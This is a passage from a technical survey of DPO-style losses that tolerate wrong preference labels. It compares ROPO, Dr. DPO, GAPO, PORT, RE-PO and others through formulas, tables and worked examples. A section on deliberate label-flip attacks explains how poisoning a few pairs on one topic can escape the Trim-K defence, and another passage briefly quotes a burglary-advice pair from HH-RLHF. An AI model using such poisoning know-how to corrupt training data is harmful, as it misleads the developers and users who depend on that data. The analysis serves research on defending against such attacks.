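With 40 percent added flips, ROPO lost at most 3.4 points of win rate, while DPO lost between 4 and 22. ROPO also led by 16 and 22 points on TL;DR with no added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset already contained many errors. Rejection sampling may also have contributed, because it trains the model to prefer the dataset's responses to its own, and the TL;DR test compares the model's responses with the dataset's.

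ROPO's stability probably comes from the whole procedure, not the loss alone. Nishimori and colleagues tested the loss without the filter or the sampling. With no added flips, it scored about 2 to 3 points above DPO. With 40 percent flips, its score fell by 5.1 points on HH-RLHF and 4.5 on UltraFeedback, about the same as DPO's drops of 4.9 and 4.8.

### Dr. DPO

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way to prepare a model for data that differ from its training set. It trains the model on the reweighting of the training examples that has the highest loss within some distance of the original data. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, used this framework to derive Distributionally Robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO). They describe it as preparation for the worst case, but their formula selects the reweighting with the highest log-likelihood, and therefore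 the lowest loss. Dr. DPO thus gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits.

According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), KLDPO takes the usual approach of raising the weight of pairs with above-average loss. This can help when the mix of prompts changes after training, but it worsens DPO's existing problem with wrong labels.

The Dr. DPO loss is

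L = −β′ log mean[exp(log σ(z)/β′)],

where the mean runs over the pairs in a batch and β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. The expression inside the mean equals σ(z) raised to the power 1/β′. Each pair's DPO weight, σ(−z), is therefore multiplied by σ(z)^(1/β′) and divided by the batch average of that factor. A very large β′ gives back ordinary DPO, while a small one nearly removes disputed pairs. Suppose a batch has two pairs, whose log-likelihoods are −0.1 and −1.0. At β′ = 0.1 the multipliers are 2.0 and almost 0, and at β′ = 1 they are 1.42 and 0.58.

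Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1, which makes the loss minus the logarithm of the average σ(z). This is lowest exactly where the average sigmoid loss is lowest, so default Dr. DPO is equivalent to the sigmoid loss, apart from the effect of averaging within batches. It tolerates uniform flips to the same degree and likewise cannot learn how strong a preference is.

The next table gives each loss's weights relative to its weight at a margin of zero.

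| Margin | DPO | ROPO, α = 14 | Sigmoid, or Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 | Dr. DPO with β′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.99 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| −3 | 1.91 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 1.46 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| +3 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and measured how often the model's implicit reward agreed with the labels of test pairs. Without added label flips, accuracy was 66.2 percent for Dr. DPO, 64.4 for rDPO and 63.6 for DPO. With 40 percent of labels flipped, accuracy fell to 58.8, 57.1 and 55.2 percent, respectively. Every method lost 7 to 8 points, and Dr. DPO remained the most accurate.

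The win rates are harder to interpret. GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 56.7 percent of the time with no added flips and 61.7 percent when 40 percent of the labels were flipped, while DPO's win rate fell from 54.4 to 49.0 percent. Flipping that many labels should not improve a model, and Dr. DPO's accuracy fell over the same range. The 5-point rise suggests that other factors, such as chance or response style, affect these win rates about as much as the choice of loss does.

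### Other ways to set the weights

DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues' method for uncertain soft labels, relies on disagreement between annotators. For each pair, it takes the share q of votes for one response, or a judge's probability, and allows the true share to differ from q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ is a setting. It then trains on the value in that range that gives the current model the highest loss. With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.6, the range runs from 0.445 to 0.755. A model that favours the majority's choice trains towards 0.445, and one that favours the minority's choice trains towards 0.755. Both targets push the margin back to zero, so the pair has no lasting effect. At q = 0.9, the target for a model that agrees with the majority is 0.805, so the pair still affects training.

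The size of the adjustment depends only on the votes, and the simple formula adds almost no computation. But when each pair has a single label, q is 0 or 1, so the range shrinks to a single point and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO.

Winsorized DPO (wDPO), from 2026, is named after winsorizing, a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with less extreme ones. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reweighting whole pairs to limit the influence of outliers. wDPO is unrelated to WDPO, an earlier method for handling changes in the data distribution.

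Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO) gives less weight to pairs whose margin drops more under a small change to the model's parameters. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, define the margin as the difference between the two responses' average log-probability per token, without a reference model. For each batch, GAPO finds the small parameter change that would lower the average margin fastest and computes every pair's margin after that change. The drop in a pair's margin is its anchor gap, Γ, and its weight is βσ(γ − βΓ), where γ is a target margin.

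It isn't clear why wrong labels should have large gaps. To a first approximation, the gap measures how closely a pair's update agrees with the rest of the batch, so a wrong label among mostly right ones should have a smaller gap. The case for GAPO therefore rests on experiments. With 20 percent of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Mistral-7B scored 27.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled measure under GAPO, 27.4 under Dr. DPO and 25.1 under SimPO, a standard loss that uses the same kind of margin. Without added flips, GAPO scored 35.7 and SimPO 32.1. Each GAPO step takes about twice as long, but SimPO reached only 33.0 with twice as many training passes.

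PORT sets a weight for each token position, because a bad response can contain good passages and a good one can contain errors. It ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch and compares the chosen and rejected tokens at the same position. If the rejected token has rank F_l and the chosen token F_w, both between 0 and 1, the weight is

w = γ exp[−ρ(F_l − F_w)].

Zhu and colleagues set PORT's scaling settings, γ and ρ, to 1.5 and 0.3. The weight falls when the model assigns the rejected token a much higher probability than the chosen one. At those settings, the weight stays between 1.11 and 2.02, so PORT never comes close to removing a token. Every weight is also above 1, which has much the same effect as a larger β and may account for some of PORT's gain.

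According to the theory behind PORT, weights should be low where errors are likely and the update would be large. PORT uses token ranks as a proxy for both because they require no extra computation. Over 8,752 tokens, the ranks had a correlation of 0.45 with the theoretical quantity. With 30 percent of AlpacaFarm labels flipped, Llama-2-7B's win rate was 67.6 percent with PORT, 61.6 percent with Dr. DPO and 56.8 percent with DPO. On Qwen3-4B, PORT reached 53.6 percent, close to the 52.5 percent of Dr. DPO and the 53.8 percent of SamS, a method that selects which pairs to train on in each batch.

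### Judging labels by the model they train

Except for DPO-PRO, these methods judge each label using a model that is learning from the same labels, so they also reduce the weight of correct labels on pairs the model has not yet learned.

Suppose every label is correct, and the longer response is better in 70 percent of pairs. Early in training, the model has learned only to favour length, by a margin m. Under DPO, the 30 percent of pairs where the shorter response is better gain weight as m grows, and they stop its growth at m = 0.85. Each of these exceptions then has more than twice the weight of any other pair, which helps the model learn to distinguish them. Under the sigmoid loss, all pairs have equal weight, so m keeps growing because the exceptions are outnumbered. By the time m reaches 5, each exception has a weight of 0.007. Until the model learns to distinguish the exceptions, the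 sigmoid loss treats their correct labels exactly as it would treat flipped ones.

Harsher settings can make an early mistake permanent. If 74 percent of the labels in a group of similar pairs favour the better response, DPO moves the model towards giving that response a probability of 0.74, whatever the starting point. The sigmoid loss also always moves the model towards the better response, though slowly. Dr. DPO with β′ = 0.5 does so only if the model already gives the better response a probability above 0.26. Below that, the wrong labels fit the model so much better that they outweigh the correct majority, and training makes the mistake worse. Wu and colleagues found that the best β′ falls as the flip rate rises, so a team with very noisy data has a reason to move towards these harsher settings.

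Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that removing disputed pairs lets the model's margins grow, so a fixed cut-off then flags even more pairs. Their method therefore divides every margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread before applying the cut-off. It keeps pairs whose labels agree with the model at full weight and reverses the labels that disagree with it most strongly. Its win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 percent.

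Experiments with known label flips show how often down-weighted labels are wrong. Among the fifth of TL;DR pairs with the highest loss under ROPO, 60 percent had flipped labels, compared with 34 percent under DPO. Both losses fall steadily as the margin rises, so they would rank pairs in the same order for any one model. ROPO's advantage must therefore come from training a model that had fitted fewer of the wrong labels. Even so, 40 percent of the pairs ROPO would drop still had their original labels. GAPO was less precise. With 20 percent of labels flipped overall, 30.1 percent were flipped in the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9 percent in the fifth with the highest.

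Even a perfect model could not always tell whether a label was flipped. Luo and colleagues consider a judge that has the true preference probabilities and sees one label, which is as likely to have been flipped as not. If the true margin is z, the judge errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|z|), which is 27 percent at a margin of 1 and 5 percent at 3. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of around log n or larger, which is 11.5 for 100,000 pairs.

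The same reasoning applies at a flip rate of 0.2. When a label goes against the response that most people prefer, it may be a flip or a genuine minority opinion:

| Share of people who prefer the better response | Labels against it | Of those, flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 44% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 26% | 69% |
| 0.99 | 21% | 96% |

On close pairs, then, even a perfect model that treated every dispute as an error would be wrong about three times in four.

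The damage on clean data varies widely. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports win rates for several methods against DPO trained on the same labels, using Qwen2.5-7B, so 50 percent is a tie. On the Nectar-60k dataset, ROPO won only 25.9 percent of comparisons without added flips but 69.3 percent with 30 percent flips. On ORPO-mix-40k, it roughly tied with DPO without added flips, at 50.3 percent, and won 68.7 percent with 30 percent flips. Dr. DPO's results on Nectar-60k changed less, from 46.2 to 54.3 percent. If a team's labels are mostly right, ROPO can therefore do much more harm than the label errors would.

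The effect of the weights also depends on when they are applied. Zhu and colleagues prove that their weighting brings the average update closer to the clean one under certain conditions. For uniform flips, the model's average probability for the wrong response must be below the flip rate ε. That probability is one half at the start of training, so the condition fails for any ε below one half, and down-weighting removes more correct signal than error. Down-weighting helps later, once the model separates most pairs and begins to memorise the remaining labels. This is a reason to start with plain DPO and add the weights afterwards. PORT applies its weights from the start, and in a test on 128 pairs it learned the pairs that the initial model found ambiguous much more slowly than the rest, whereas under DPO the two groups' losses fell almost together.

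A loss can use information from outside the model instead of relying only on the model's own judgment of a pair. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues shrink a pair's update when an ensemble of models is uncertain about it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* tunes the pair weights against an objective separate from the training loss. An ensemble trained on the same labels can still reproduce the labels' systematic errors, so the most independent check is a second judgment of the pair itself, such as the extra votes that DPO-PRO requires.

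## What each method assumes about errors, and where the assumptions fail

A robust loss has no information about which labels are wrong, so it relies on an assumption about how the errors arose. The table lists these assumptions and also includes two methods that remove pairs: Trim-K, which defends against deliberate flips, and filtering by an outside judge.

| Method | Errors it assumes | What the team must supply | What happens if this is wrong |
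|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Nothing extra | The model fits the errors |
| cDPO | Uniform flips | ε | Preferences stay too weak, or errors survive where they cluster |
| rDPO | Uniform flips | ε | Too high a value turns majority preferences into certainties |
| Mixture likelihood (UDPO) | Uniform flips | ε | The same as rDPO, but more slowly |
| Symmetric losses | Uniform flips | Nothing extra | The model becomes certain of any error that most labels share |
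| *RE-PO* | One flip rate per annotator, one true preference for everybody | Annotator identities and a reasonable starting model | Unusual tastes count as errors |
| FA-DPO | A flip rate that depends on the pair's features | Features that predict errors | The correction lands on the wrong pairs |
| R3M | Rare errors on any pair | A penalty, λ | Frequent errors distort the reward |
| ROPO | Wrong labels have the highest losses | The share of pairs to drop | Correct labels on hard pairs disappear |
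| Dr. DPO | Wrong labels fit the model badly | β′ | Early mistakes can become permanent |
| GAPO | Wrong labels have unstable margins | The size of the test change | The weights say little about errors |
| Reliability weights (Luo and colleagues) | Mostly correct labels | A cut-off and a first fit in the right direction | Correct labels lose weight |
| Trim-K | At most K flips, on any pairs | An upper limit, K | Too high removes good pairs; too low voids the guarantee |
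| Filtering by an outside judge | Errors lie where the judge disagrees | A judge | The data take on the judge's biases |

Luo and colleagues point out that the proofs behind the earlier robust losses mostly concern the trained model's error or the convergence of training. Those proofs don't show that a method finds the wrong labels when a constant fraction of all labels is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that their own method does, but only in a linear model whose margins grow faster than log n. The proof doesn't cover the settings they used for language models.

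### Errors on close pairs

Annotators are most likely to choose wrongly when two responses are nearly equal, and those are the pairs on which the Bradley–Terry model already predicts disagreement. The model's own randomness can be large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the model for one experiment without adding any errors, and 33.6 percent of them differed from the order of the true rewards.

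Close pairs are also common. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who were allowed to call two responses equal did so in 30.9 percent of direct comparisons, and their separate ratings of the two responses tied in 40.8 percent of cases. An interface that forces a choice turns such ties into labels that are little better than random.

Labels on close pairs provide almost no information about the flip rate ε. If the true margin is z, the share of labels that favour the better response is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z). For small margins this is roughly ½ + (1 − 2ε)z/4, so we can estimate only the product of 1 − 2ε and z. Flipping a fifth of the labels therefore has about the same effect on close pairs as flipping none and multiplying every margin by 0.6. The two cases differ noticeably only at large margins, where the share levels off at 0.8 with flips and approaches 1 without them. The last column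 shows how many labels it takes for the difference to reach two standard errors.

| True margin | Labels for the better response, 20% flips | The same, no flips and margins 0.6 times as large | Labels needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 57.4% | about 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 63.9% | 64.6% | about 19,000 |
| 2 | 72.8% | 76.9% | about 500 |
| 4 | 78.9% | 91.7% | about 40 |

In effect, only pairs of very unequal quality can be used to estimate the flip rate, so the estimate measures how often annotators mislabel easy pairs. If they mislabel close pairs more often, one label per pair isn't enough to detect it.

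*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) describes a way to estimate the flip rate on held-out comparisons. The method fits a reward on four-fifths of the comparisons and freezes it. It then jointly fits the flip rate and a new scale for the margins on the remaining fifth, because an error in the scale would otherwise look like flips. Estimating the rate on the training comparisons gives too low a value. *RE-PO* and FA-DPO both learn their flip rates from the training pairs, so they may also underestimate them.

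Even a correct average flip rate can give wrong targets when flip rates differ between pairs. Suppose half the pairs are close, with a true preference of 0.60 and a flip rate of 30 percent, and half are clear, with a true preference of 0.95 and a flip rate of 2 percent. Using the average flip rate of 16 percent, rDPO and the mixture likelihood have a target of 0.56 on the close pairs, hardly better than DPO's 0.54. On the clear pairs, where DPO's target of 0.93 was nearly right, their target is above 1, which pushes the model towards certainty.

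Errors on clear pairs are much easier to catch. Luo and colleagues simulated data in which only pairs with a margin of at least 3.5 had flipped labels. Their method flagged 95 percent of the flips and 0.8 percent of the correct labels. A simple regression that drops the worst-fitting comparisons did about as well, with 94 and 0.4 percent. When they instead flipped UltraFeedback labels at random and trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, their method flagged only 30 or 31 percent of the flips, along with 11 to 13 percent of the correct labels.

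### Errors that point one way

Uniform flips weaken every preference by the same factor, whereas a bias moves labels in one direction. For example, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that the assertiveness of a response skews how many factual errors people see in it. They also report preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. A loss with a single error rate ε cannot represent biased errors. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* describes them with two error rates for each pair, one for each true order of the responses.

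Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs with an undisputed better response, which is the longer one in 600 pairs and the shorter one in 400. The annotators like long answers. They mislabel 5 percent of the pairs in which the longer response is better and 60 percent of those in which the shorter one is. That makes 270 wrong labels, so an expert audit would put ε at 0.27. If the model can tell the two kinds of pair apart, it gives the better response these probabilities:

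| Loss, with ε = 0.27 where needed | Longer response is better | Shorter response is better |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| cDPO | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| rDPO or mixture likelihood | towards 1 | 0.28 |
| Sigmoid loss | towards 1 | towards 0 |

Models trained with any of the losses in the table rank the longer response higher on every pair. The rDPO correction makes this error worse because it treats the correct labels, which are in the minority, as flipped and strengthens the preference expressed by the majority.

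Methods that use the model's own margins to assess labels also fail here. Once the model favours longer responses, its margins contradict the 190 labels that favour a shorter response, and 160 of those labels are correct. ROPO's filter, which drops the worst-fitting fifth of the pairs, would remove all 190 and leave no pair in which the shorter response is labelled better. FA-DPO allows flip rates above one half, but its features don't depend on which response is better. Unless the two kinds of pair differ in some other way, it would assign a flip rate of about 0.27 to both.

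An outside judge with no preference for length would dispute the 270 wrong labels instead. Such a judge may be hard to find, since language-model judges can favour long answers too. AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-adjusted score for this reason. A team that knows about the bias can also correct for length directly, as the DPO variant R-DPO does.

Cho and colleagues tested GAPO on a bias in the opposite direction. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF after flipping labels by response length so that the data favoured shorter answers. The table shows how often each model ranked test pairs correctly, with random flips in the last row for comparison.

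| Flipped labels | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10%, by length | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20%, by length | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30%, by length | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40%, by length | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |
| 40%, at random | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 |

Flipping 10 percent of the labels by length hurt DPO more than flipping 40 percent at random. Dr. DPO lost little accuracy at 10 percent but fell below chance from 20 percent onwards, as expected of a loss that gives more weight to labels that match the model's existing predictions. GAPO lost accuracy more gradually, and by 40 percent it only matched DPO. DPO scored lower at 10 percent than at 20, so gaps of two or three points may be random variation.

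The rule-based flips in Xu and colleagues' experiments had a similar effect, because they reversed every label in some regions of the data. On HH_Golden, raising the share of flipped labels from 10 to 40 percent lowered Pythia-1B's accuracy from 96.7 to 56.8 percent with rDPO, from 93.2 to 60.9 with cDPO and from 93.3 to 62.0 with ROPO. Accuracy stayed near 99 percent with FA-DPO, which fits the kind of rule that produced the flips.

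Luo and colleagues' simulations distinguish the two kinds of damage. Random flips mostly make the learned preferences too weak, which rDPO can repair. When the researchers tied the flips to an irrelevant feature, the learned preferences also pointed in the wrong direction. On average, the DPO and rDPO estimates were both about 34 degrees away from the true direction, and the estimate from Luo and colleagues' own method was 32 degrees away, compared with 9 degrees for a model trained on the correct labels.

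### Bad pairs that are not flips

All these losses assume that one of the two labels is right, so a bad label should be reversed. Yeh and colleagues found that this assumption seldom holds when they looked for the causes of unreliable labels in HH-RLHF. They examined pairs on which annotators tended to disagree, and pairs for which annotators agreed that both responses were bad.

| Source of unreliability | Pairs with low agreement | Pairs with two bad responses |
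|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% | 0% |
| Both responses harmful | 0% | 39% |
| Both responses false or irrelevant | 4% | 36% |

In one pair, a user planning to rob a neighbour's house asks whether to go late at night. The chosen response discusses when the neighbours are least alert, and the rejected one warns the user to be very quiet. Annotators had no "both are bad" option, so they had to prefer one response even though both gave burglary advice.

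No loss based on the margin can teach the model to avoid both answers. The margin is the difference between their rewards, so lowering both rewards by the same amount doesn't change the loss. At best, a robust loss can give the pair no weight, which has the same effect as removing it. ROPO could do more harm than removal. If the pair were in the fifth of pairs that ROPO drops, the model would write new responses to the prompt, and ROPO would label the original burglary advice as better than any of them, including a refusal.

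Many teams fine-tune the model on the chosen responses before preference training, as Yeh and Li do in their benchmark. If a chosen response is harmful, a robust preference loss can't stop the model from learning to imitate it in that earlier stage, but removing the pair from the dataset protects both stages.

Some prompts are unsuitable whichever response wins. Yeh and colleagues found casual greetings and requests to guess the user's eye colour. In multi-turn conversations, a poor early answer also becomes part of the prompt for the final comparison. Yeh and Li therefore define low-quality preference data to include bad prompts and responses as well as bad labels.

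When annotators apply different criteria, they may disagree without any label being wrong. For example, one user wanted a program to read e-books aloud. The chosen response asked about budget and format, while the rejected one immediately named a program. Some people value the extra precision, while others prefer the quick answer. Votes or annotator identities can reveal this disagreement, but a loss that assumes a uniform error rate ε treats the less common preference as a labeling error.

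### How a reliability estimate can silence a minority

*RE-PO* assumes that each pair has a single preference that everybody would report if nobody made mistakes. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 80 percent of annotators like short answers and 20 percent like detailed ones. Everyone labels the same mix of pairs. All annotators agree on 70 percent of the pairs, and on the other 30 percent they choose purely by style.

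Let the model start with a probability of 0.95 for the shared preferences and 0.80 for the majority's style, and let every annotator start with a flip rate of 0.1. A minority annotator's label on a style pair is then correct, according to the formula, with probability

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69.

The majority's style labels get 0.97. The model next trains on these values and the method updates the flip rates. If the model fits the new targets exactly each time, the rounds go as follows:

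| Round | Probability that a minority style label is correct | Flip rate assigned to minority annotators | Model's probability for the majority's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.99 |

The minority's flip rate approaches 0.30, exactly the share of pairs on which they differ from everyone else. The model starts with the correct split of 80 to 20 but ends up predicting with probability close to 1 that people prefer short answers. Plain DPO, fitted ideally, would have kept the split. Real training takes fewer and less exact steps, so the effect would usually be smaller, though in the same direction.

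FA-DPO could not distinguish a mostly correct dataset from a mostly reversed one by the labels alone, and a theorem in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) shows the same ambiguity when a method estimates how far to trust each expert. The result depends on the starting point in both cases. In the second, starting with equal trust in all experts lets a reliable majority set the direction. Modelling the groups explicitly does not always help. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), Zhao and Xia proved in 2019 that different mixtures of Bradley–Terry populations can produce the same comparison data.

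The *RE-PO* results on MultiPref fit this concern. *RE-PO* found a group with high flip rates among the 227 annotators for both language models and for every starting reliability from 0.80 to 0.99. The paper calls these annotators noisy and their labels "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences", but nobody checked whether they were careless or had unusual tastes.

If a filter deleted the same labels, a reviewer could list the missing pairs and count how many came from each group. Reweighting keeps every label and annotator in the dataset, but the minority's views lose their influence during training. A dataset card listing 227 annotators would still be accurate even if some of them had almost no effect on the model.

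A team can log soft weights and average them by annotator or topic with little effort, and *RE-PO* plots the reliability of every annotator. But the log helps only if somebody reads it, and it can't show which people lost influence without annotator identities, which many datasets don't record. Soft weights can also preserve more of a minority's influence than a filter does, although this advantage shrinks as training continues. In the first round of the example, a minority style label still has a 69 percent chance of being correct, and training weights it accordingly, whereas a filter that drops every label that disagrees with the model would remove it at once.

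### Deliberate flips

An attacker chooses which labels to reverse, so a typical error rate is of little use. The defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) is based instead on the harm each reversal could do. In a log-linear policy, reversing a label shifts that pair's gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features. The shift doesn't depend on the model's current parameters, and its size is the same whichever response the label favours, so a team can compute that size for every pair before training without knowing which labels the attacker reversed.

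Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts, and Soft-Trim-K lowers their weights gradually. Neither tries to work out which labels an attacker reversed. The guarantee covers any set of at most K flips: the average gradient on the trimmed data stays within a fixed distance of the gradient on the full, clean data. With N pairs, S for the sum of the K largest shifts and δ for the next largest, that distance is at most

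(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term limits the effect of removing good pairs, and the second limits what the attacker can do with the remaining pairs. If N is 100,000, K is 1,000, the thousand largest shifts average 0.10, and the next largest is 0.05, the bound is 0.0015 + 0.0005 = 0.0020.

Plain DPO has a smaller bound without any defence, because K flips can move its average gradient by at most S/N, which is 0.0010 here. The formula therefore doesn't prove that trimming helps. Trimming does help if the removed pairs resemble the rest, because the first term then overstates the effect of removing them, and the main remaining error is the attacker's 0.0005. In the paper's experiments, removing pairs was most useful when the flips were concentrated on high-impact pairs.

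The team also has to know an upper limit, K, on the number of flips. If it sets K to 1,000 and nobody has attacked the data, it loses the 1,000 good pairs whose responses differ most. The theory also assumes a log-linear policy and training that stays near the reference model. Tests beyond log-linear policies have so far covered only small models.

An attack on a single topic is especially hard to cover. The contractor who reverses every label about one company needs to flip only 100 of 100,000 pairs, and Trim-K may remove none of them because they may not be among the 100 pairs with the largest shifts. The theory bounds the change in the trained model by dividing the gradient bound by the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction. If only 100 pairs mention the company, the loss may have very little curvature in the direction that determines the model's output about it, and the bound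 then allows a large change. Asking a second contractor to relabel a few dozen of those pairs would expose the attack.

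## How much information filtering and robust losses each keep

A team can find one dishonest contractor with a spot check, but uniform label flips are spread across the whole dataset. To deal with them, the team must choose between paying for a filter and relying on a robust loss. A short calculation shows roughly how much information each keeps.

### What a noisy label is worth

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. Here the unknown is a pair's true margin z. Under the mixture likelihood, a recorded label favours response A with probability q = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z), and the information in one label is

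I = (dq/dz)² / [q(1 − q)], where dq/dz = (1 − 2ε)σ(z)σ(−z).

At z = 0, both σ(z) and q equal one half, so

I = (1 − 2ε)² × (1/16) / (1/4) = (1 − 2ε)²/4.

A clean label (ε = 0) carries 1/4 unit of information, so n labels with a flip rate of ε carry about as much information as n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. At a flip rate of 20 percent, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 3,600 clean ones. This agrees with the error bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, under which rDPO needs about 2.8 times as many pairs at that flip rate as it does with clean labels.

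The rule is exact only for evenly matched pairs. For all others, it overstates how much information a noisy label keeps. When one response is clearly better, nearly all clean labels agree, and the rare disagreements show how strong the preference is. Even a few flipped labels obscure those disagreements. At ε = 0.2, a noisy label carries 36 percent as much information as a clean one at a margin of zero, 19 percent at a margin of 2 and 9 percent at a margin of 3.

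A better loss can't get around this limit. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) show more generally, in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, that random flips reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two label distributions to at most (1 − 2ε)² times its original value. This divergence measures how easily one can distinguish the distributions from data. For labels deliberately flipped to protect annotators' privacy, Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) prove in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* that every estimator's squared error must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)² as the flip rate nears one half.

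Some losses extract less information than the limit allows. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) compares a corrected loss of the rDPO kind with the likelihood, and finds that their relative efficiency depends on the noise rates and on where the examples lie. Suppose a model has one weight to learn, half the pairs have a margin of 1 and half a margin of 3, and ε is 0.2. rDPO then extracts about three-quarters as much information as the mixture likelihood. But the likelihood's loss may not be convex, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues could bound its error only when the flip rate is below the lowest probability, across pairs, that an annotator genuinely prefers the less favored response. If margins reach 2, the flip rate must be below 12 percent.

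### One dataset, five treatments

As an example, suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of which have flipped labels. A filter flags 60 percent of the flipped pairs (1,200) and wrongly flags 10 percent of the correct ones (800). For now, the example assumes that a flag depends only on whether the label was flipped, and that the loss always uses the right flip rate.

| Treatment | Pairs used | Flipped | Worth in clean pairs |
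|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, one flip rate | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Delete half at random | 5,000 | 20% | 1,800 |
| Delete the flagged pairs | 8,000 | 10% | 5,120 |
| Reverse the flagged labels, one flip rate | 10,000 | 16% | 4,624 |
| Keep everything, separate flip rates | 10,000 | 10% of unflagged, 60% of flagged | 5,200 |

Deleting pairs at random only loses information. The filter helps because it adds outside information about which labels are wrong. A loss that uses the same information does slightly better than deletion, and can never do worse, because (1 − 2ε)² is never negative. A uniform loss doesn't use this information, so it stays at 3,600.

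The gain over deletion is only 80 pairs because the flagged labels are nearly random. If 90 percent of them were wrong, deletion would discard as much information as 1,280 clean pairs contain, since a label that is nearly always wrong is almost as informative as one that is nearly always right.

Relabelling does worse than deletion here because it mixes less reliable labels with more reliable ones. After the reversal, 40 percent of the flagged labels are wrong, but the loss applies the same flip rate to them as to the rest. Giving the reversed labels their own flip rate brings the total back to 5,200. With a single rate, relabelling beats deletion only if more than about 69 percent of the flagged labels were originally wrong.

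Annotator identities can supply the same kind of information. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) measures a crowd's quality by the average of (2p − 1)², where p is each worker's probability of answering correctly. This is the (1 − 2ε)² rule with a separate error rate for each person. Suppose 60 percent of annotators are always right and 40 percent guess. The overall flip rate is still 20 percent, but the 10,000 labels carry as much information as 6,000 clean ones if the loss accounts for which annotators guess.

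Reweighting pairs using only their labels adds no information. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) multiplies the loss on each example by its label's true probability divided by its recorded probability. If people prefer response A 90 percent of the time and ε is 0.2, a label for A gets a weight of 0.9/0.74 = 1.22 and a label for B gets 0.1/0.26 = 0.38. On average, the weighted loss equals the clean loss. Unlike rDPO, this method uses no negative weights, so the loss has a lower limit.

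The method needs accurate estimates of the flip rate and the recorded probabilities. With one label per pair, the probabilities would have to come from a model trained on the same data. Liu and Tao found that probabilities from an ordinary classifier worked poorly, and one of their alternatives, kernel density estimation, suits data with few dimensions, whereas language data has many. They estimate the flip rate from the example whose labels are closest to unanimous, and assume that any dissent there comes from flips. If the clearest true preference in the data is 95 percent and the real flip rate is 0.20, the estimate is 0.23.

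### The break-even condition for a filter

Suppose a filter flags a share w of the pairs, and a share r of the flagged labels are flipped. Before filtering, correct labels outnumber flipped ones by n(1 − 2ε). Deleting the flagged pairs removes nw(1 − 2r) of that surplus and leaves n(1 − w) pairs. Their value is the remaining surplus squared, divided by their number:

n[(1 − 2ε) − w(1 − 2r)]² / (1 − w).

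The filter beats a uniform loss on all the data when this exceeds n(1 − 2ε)², which simplifies to

1 − 2r < (1 − 2ε) / (1 + √(1 − w)).

For a filter that flags few pairs, the condition is approximately r > ¼ + ε/2. At a flip rate of 20 percent, deleting a small group helps if more than 35 percent of its labels are wrong, so the filter can help even when most of the labels it flags are correct.

The next table gives the largest share of correct labels that a filter can discard before it does more harm than good.

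| Share of flips caught | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 9% | 16% |
| 40% | 11% | 19% | 33% |
| 60% | 16% | 30% | 51% |
| 80% | 22% | 42% | 70% |
| 100% | 29% | 55% | 93% |

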